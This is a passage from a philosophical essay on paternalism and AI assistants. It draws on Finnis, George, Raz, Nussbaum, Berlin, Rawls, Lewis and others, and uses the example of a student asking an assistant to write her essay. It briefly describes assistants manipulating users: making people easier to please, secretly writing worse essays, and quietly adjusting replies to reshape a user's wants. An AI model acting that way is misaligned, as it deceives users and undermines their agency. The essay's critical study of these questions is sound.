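Two of the reasons Finnis finds for these limits also apply to AI. The first is that rulers can't see into people's minds, so they judge deeper motives poorly. The second is that human beings are equal by nature, so each person is free to decide certain things for herself, such as whether and whom to marry. The first reason will weaken as assistants improve, since an assistant that has talked to the student every night for a year may know more about her motives than any medieval king knew about his subjects. The second won't, because knowing someone well doesn't give you authority over her.

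### The case for morals laws

The American legal philosopher Robert George shares much of Finnis's theory of human goods but thinks governments may do more to promote them. He defends *morals laws*, which forbid acts because they are immoral, even when everyone involved is a consenting adult. He opposes the liberal view, which he describes as holding that people's moral improvement is desirable but never a valid reason for political action.

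His book *Making Men Moral* (1993) concedes that people have to make themselves moral and that laws can't do it for them. But a review of the book in First Things, also titled *Making Men Moral*, explains that people who know what is right can still be tempted to do something else, and that a penalty can make wrongdoing less attractive. George also thinks that a community has a moral environment, which its members can pollute much as a factory pollutes the air. In his view, pornography harms even people who never look at it, because it pollutes this environment.

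The environmental argument has some force in the student's case. If most of her classmates submit machine-written essays, marks will mean less, teachers may stop writing careful comments, and she will have fewer people to discuss the set text with. Developers who judge one conversation at a time will miss this harm, because each classmate's choice does her almost none, but together those choices make it harder for her to become someone who enjoys writing.

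However, this argument depends on effects on other people, so its defenders have to show that those effects occur. It can also justify banning almost anything that a majority dislikes, and people have long used it against gay relationships. George answers that only true moral judgements can justify a morals law. This requirement doesn't help much in practice, because every legislature believes its own judgements are true.

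George's point about temptation needs a similar test. If an assistant refuses to write essays, some students may form a habit of writing and come to like it, while others may switch to another assistant. Nobody can tell from the theory which will happen more often.

Limits on authority don't always benefit the people they are supposed to protect. Finnis (1994), in *Liberalism and Natural Law Theory*, points out that powerful people may want limited government so that they can exploit the weak. Similarly, a company that profits when users become dependent on its assistant can describe the product as respecting their autonomy. So a rule against imposing goods on users should come with a rule against harming them.

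### Subsidiarity

*Subsidiarity* is the principle in Catholic social teaching that governments and other higher authorities shouldn't take over what individuals, families and local groups can do for themselves, and should help them do it. Finnis finds an early, partial version of this principle in Aquinas, who thought a ruler shouldn't stop people from carrying out their own responsibilities except in an emergency.

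Pope Leo XIV applied the principle to AI in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (2026). He rejects paternalistic management of society and wants decisions made as close as possible to the people they affect. He argues that in the digital world, the state has been replaced as the highest level of authority by the large companies that control data and expertise and set the terms on which people communicate, find information and earn a living. He asks for independent checks on these companies, openness about their algorithms, and ways for people to challenge decisions. He also thinks states have to intervene so that smaller groups can play their part.

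On this principle, the student should decide whether to spend tonight on history or sleep, and her teacher should decide how much help she may use in an assignment. The company that makes the assistant could forbid it to help anyone make poison. But the company would be taking over other people's responsibilities if it decided that no assistant may write an essay for any student.

Subsidiarity is less helpful when the people closest to a decision make it badly. A father who won't let his daughter study is much closer to her than any AI company. Leo XIV would condemn him, but on the grounds of human dignity and the common good, which his encyclical also appeals to, rather than subsidiarity.

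Leo XIV takes a position on what is good for people, and he asks developers to make sure that what they cultivate in AI is "a genuine good". Yet he says that aligning AI with human values isn't enough unless people can openly discuss the ethical frameworks involved. Without that discussion, he expects whoever controls AI to build their own moral vision into it, and he doesn't want its morality to be "determined by a few". His position shows that someone can believe in objective goods and still deny that AI companies may decide alone what those goods are. The Vatican text also tells the Church to avoid paternalism and let its members take part in decisions, which may answer sceptics who are surprised to hear this view from the head of a hierarchical church.

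### Choosing a good life for oneself

Some philosophers think that a person's own choices are part of what makes her life good, so nobody else can fully provide a good life for her. Joseph Raz developed this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz was a perfectionist who thought governments may promote better ways of life, but he also thought that, at least in modern societies, people live well only if they partly shape their own lives.

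For Raz, this kind of autonomy requires the mental ability to make plans, a good enough range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and can't get out. The man has enough food to survive and can choose when to eat or whether to scratch his left ear. He has plenty of choices but isn't autonomous, because none of them lets him shape his life.

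The kinds of options Raz cared about need support from other people. Nobody can choose to be an orchestral violinist where there are no orchestras. Raz therefore approved of governments subsidising worthwhile activities. He thought autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so he saw no value in bad options for their own sake. Even so, he opposed punishing harmless immorality, because prison takes away good options along with bad ones.

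By this reasoning, the assistant should at least offer good coaching and not trick the student into it. It is less clear that the assistant may never refuse to write the essay, since a refusal is much milder than prison. How coercive a refusal is depends on how easily she can go elsewhere. It barely limits her if she has a dozen other assistants to choose from, but it removes the option altogether if her school allows only this one.

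Sen and Nussbaum's *capability approach* similarly distinguishes giving people opportunities from making people use them. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the one fasting could choose to eat. A government that follows this approach makes sure that everybody can eat and lets people fast if they want to. Nussbaum lists ten such capabilities, including health, practical reason, friendship and play. She would let a person with time to play spend it all at work. She makes an exception for children, whom the state may require to go to school, because they will need what they learn there to have real choices as adults.

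The distinction between having a capability and using it is harder to draw for skills. Someone who fasts this week can eat next week, but if the student gets every essay from an assistant for three years, she may no longer be able to write one. An assistant that leaves it entirely to her whether to practice may help her lose the skill. That could justify a warning while the loss is still easy to reverse, and perhaps an occasional exercise so that she can check how well she still writes. If she is an adult and still prefers to let the skill go, Nussbaum's approach gives the assistant little reason to stop her.

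Alex John London and Hoda Heidari apply the capability approach to AI in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They argue that a system benefits someone when it makes her better able to pursue her own life plan and respects her basic rights. They count unjustified paternalism, deception, coercion, exploitation and domination as distinct ways of failing her. An assistant that secretly wrote worse essays would deceive the student, and so fail her even if she learned more. But their account relies on knowing her life plan, and the student hasn't decided how much of her life to give to the violin.

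### Berlin's warning about the higher self

An assistant that knows the student wants to enjoy writing might claim that a refusal gives her what she really wants. In his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained why this kind of claim is dangerous. He contrasted *negative* liberty, or freedom from interference by other people, with *positive* liberty, or being your own master.

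Self-mastery suggests that a person has two parts, a rational "higher" self that should be in charge and a "lower" self full of impulses. Rulers can then identify the higher self with whatever they think people should want. When they force someone to obey, they can say they are setting him free, because he would agree if he were wiser. Berlin accepted that it can be right to coerce people for their own good, as we do with children. He objected to the claim that their higher selves have already agreed, so they aren't being coerced.

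Any target based on second-order desires divides people in a similar way. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Such targets have one advantage over the doctrines Berlin feared, because the person, like the student who wishes to enjoy writing, actually has the higher desire and can usually describe it.

The danger grows as the system relies less on what she says. If she sets a rule on Sunday, she knows what it is and can change it. If the system infers her wishes from her behaviour, she may not recognise them. If the system tries to work out what she would want after years of reflection, she may have no way to show that its conclusion is wrong, because it can attribute any objection to her lower self.

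The Sunday rule won't help her much if she can cancel it instantly at 11 p.m. But if she can never cancel it, the assistant will be enforcing a decision she may have good reason to regret. She could choose in advance how long a cancellation should take, with an exception for emergencies.

A desire also isn't the same as consent. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes hasn't given strangers permission to take them from him. The student's hopes can justify offering her coaching, but a system can't justify withholding the essay by saying she endorses being refused unless she has agreed to a rule that allows it. A second-order target that requires this kind of agreement avoids most of Berlin's objection. If agreement isn't required, a system that serves endorsed desires can be more misleading than an open paternalist, who admits that he is overriding what people want.

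### Steering without meaning to

Developers can't avoid these problems by giving people whatever they choose, because preference-based systems steer people too. The assistant trained on the student's ten choices would hardly ever offer her coaching, and after a few months she might forget that coaching was an option. Carroll and colleagues showed that an assistant can even gain by making people easier to please.

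An assistant also has to reply before it knows what the student wants tonight, and many people will accept the first reply they get. Whoever designs the training decides what that reply will be, if only by choosing whose comparisons of replies to collect. Since no one set out to promote her good or anyone else's idea of it, perhaps no one will feel obliged to defend the result.

This kind of steering usually isn't paternalism, because it doesn't aim at her good. A company that keeps her watching videos to sell more advertisements isn't being paternalistic either. In both cases she can still object to the steering, but not on the grounds that it's paternalistic.

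### Testing whether assistants support people's agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues tried to measure this kind of influence in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025). They tested whether AI assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, and maintain social boundaries. Language models wrote and checked the users' messages and graded the assistants' replies.

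AI assistants of the time showed low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models supported it most overall but were the worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. More capable models weren't consistently better, and neither were models with more training in following instructions.

These measures can conflict, so a developer can do well on one and badly on another. An assistant that offers to coach the student encourages her to learn, but it may also press a value on someone who only asked for an essay. Averaging the six scores builds in an unstated judgement about how much encouragement is too much. Like the Flourishing AI Benchmark, HumanAgencyBench grades replies and doesn't follow real users.

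Developers could also reverse the values in a test. One imaginary student would say that she is giving up the violin for history, and another that she is giving up history for the violin. If the assistant questions only the second decision, it probably favours knowledge over music, whatever its developers intended. The test would reveal a ranking that users otherwise couldn't see, though it wouldn't show which decision is right.

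### May anyone govern by a theory of the good?

Suppose a company found such a ranking in its assistant and decided to keep it. John Rawls gave the best-known argument against imposing one through the state. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free people will always disagree about religion and the good life, even if they are all reasonable and well informed, because the evidence is complicated, their experiences differ, and they weigh the same considerations differently. Political power belongs to all citizens, so Rawls thought its basic principles should be acceptable to every reasonable citizen. A constitution shouldn't depend on Aquinas's view that God is our ultimate end, or on an atheist's view that there is no God.

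Jonathan Quong took this further in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He objected even to mild measures, such as subsidising opera to improve the lives of people who would otherwise have spent the money on something else. He considered this paternalistic because it rests on a judgement that they can't make good decisions for themselves. His definition of paternalism requires that negative judgement, but not any interference with a person's liberty. Offering coaching first would therefore be paternalistic if the developers did it because they thought students couldn't be trusted to decide, but not if they just wanted students to know about it.

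Perfectionists reply that people disagree about justice at least as much as they disagree about the good life, so if disagreement bars governments from acting on ideas about the good, it should also bar them from acting on ideas about fair taxation. Quong answers that people who disagree about justice usually share some basic commitments, such as to freedom and equality, and disagree about what follows from them. A Catholic and an atheist who argue about the purpose of life may share no such premises.

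Quong's argument is a good reason to keep religious faith out of a list of goods for everyone, but a weak reason to keep out health or friendship. A Catholic and an atheist can easily agree that health and friendship are good for people, and they may find it harder to agree about taxes.

Perfectionists can also argue that people won't have equal access to all goods if the government refuses to promote any. Raz thought some valuable activities need public support, and without it people will mostly be offered whatever is profitable. Similarly, an AI company can sell finished essays more easily than two years of coaching, so if developers leave everything to demand, AI coaching may never become very good.

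Rawls's argument may not apply to AI companies. It concerns the basic institutions of a state, which people can't easily leave and which can force them to obey. A church or a university may teach a contested view of the good because people can go elsewhere. An AI company resembles a university if users can choose among many different assistants. It becomes more like a state if a few companies supply everyone, and schools and employers require people to use their products. Leo XIV fears roughly this situation. The faith scores in Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark might therefore be a suitable way to judge an assistant that a church offers to its members, but not one that a government gives to every citizen.

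### Fair principles and norms for roles

Like Rawls, Gabriel wants principles that people can accept despite their different moral beliefs. He contrasts a minimalist approach of tying AI to some plausible set of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes with a maximalist one of looking for the best values for a whole society or the world. He thinks we may eventually need more than the minimum, since a safe system can still be far from what is best. But he sees the main task as finding a fair way to choose principles, not discovering the true morality and programming it in.

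Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI when people disagree about what is good. We could look for principles that people around the world already accept, such as human rights. We could ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own wealth, abilities or beliefs. Or we could combine people's actual views, for instance by voting.

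Human rights have wide support, but they are too general to settle whether an assistant should write an essay. The veil of ignorance may lead to more detailed principles, but philosophers disagree about what people behind it would choose. Voting gives definite results, but these can depend on the voting rule and on which options are available, as they did for the five students who ranked the essay, the outline and the coaching.

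Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we should build many AI systems, each following norms suited to its social role, instead of looking for one set of values for one powerful system. They want everyone with a stake in a role to negotiate its norms. People who disagree about whether history is worth studying can still agree that a history tutor shouldn't write her pupils' essays. They can also agree that a secretary should type what she is given without considering whether it will improve her employer's character.

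Role-based norms also handle paternalism fairly well. If the student chooses a tutor knowing that tutors don't write essays, she has accepted in advance that it will refuse to write hers. She can use a different assistant when she wants an essay written. This approach could also change the data that developers collect. A person may prefer to get a finished essay and still judge that providing it would be bad tutoring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that current methods fail to distinguish such preferences from such judgments.

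But most people use the same assistant for almost everything, and there are no long-established norms for a machine that serves as both tutor and secretary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it should follow the ideal of a good assistant, but the original disagreement was about what that ideal requires. A developer could let users choose the role, though the student may choose "secretary" every night for the same reasons that she chooses the essay.

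Negotiation can also produce unfair norms if some people have much more power than others. Hill's deferential wife follows the norms of her role perfectly, and many people in her society may approve of those norms. To criticise such a role, we need a standard that doesn't come from the agreement, such as a list of rights, capabilities or basic goods. Role-based norms therefore reduce how often people have to agree about the good, but they don't remove the need entirely.

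### A few people shaping everyone's values

Even a fair negotiation would include only people alive now. C. S. Lewis worried about later generations in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that when humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. He imagined a generation that learns to shape human nature as it likes, in which a tiny group of "conditioners" would decide what everyone after them would value.

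Parents and teachers have always tried to influence children's values. But according to Lewis, they used to pass on a moral law that they thought applied to them too. He called it the *Tao*, a Chinese term he used for something close to natural law. He compared these teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would believe in no such law, so he compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

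The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that some AI researchers expect something quite close to this. If AI makes it possible to fix the values that guide the future, the people who control it could end up in the conditioners' position. Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes involves programmers who remind Carlsmith of the conditioners. He adds that a worldwide democratic vote would only partly solve the problem, because the voters would be few compared with everyone their decision would affect. Developers also can't just decline to shape an AI's values, because there is no neutral set for it to have by default.

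Carlsmith takes Lewis's fear seriously on the assumption that an objective morality exists. People who stopped believing in it could then lose sight of something very important. They would also lack a kind of authority that the old teachers had, because they would be imposing their own will on others instead of pointing to a standard that applies to everyone. But he thinks that Lewis's book is often philosophically sloppy, and that Lewis never properly considers the possibility that no such morality exists.

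Lewis seems to put too much weight on what the teacher believes. In one of his examples, a Roman father teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father sincerely believes this, Lewis regards him as a teacher and not a propagandist. But the father could still be wrong, and his son could die for nothing. Someone certain that he knows the moral law may also be less willing to listen to objections than someone with doubts.

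We can distinguish teaching from conditioning by their methods, even if we don't know whether morality is objective. A teacher gives reasons, and her pupil can argue or leave. An assistant that explains why it suggests coaching and accepts the student's answer is closer to a teacher than one that quietly adjusts its replies until the student wants something different.

Explanations matter less if only a few people can change the system. Su (2026), in *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment*, describes alignment as a version of the old theological problem of how to bind a powerful being so that it reliably does good. She draws on historians of technology to argue that movements expecting the world to be transformed tend to bypass ordinary institutions, and that technological culture can leave questions of interpretation to a small group of experts.

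Constitutions offer a partial remedy, because most include an amendment procedure. Developers could likewise publish the values they train into a system and give outsiders a regular chance to change them. Developers can't consult people who haven't been born, but they can avoid decisions that those people would be unable to reverse.
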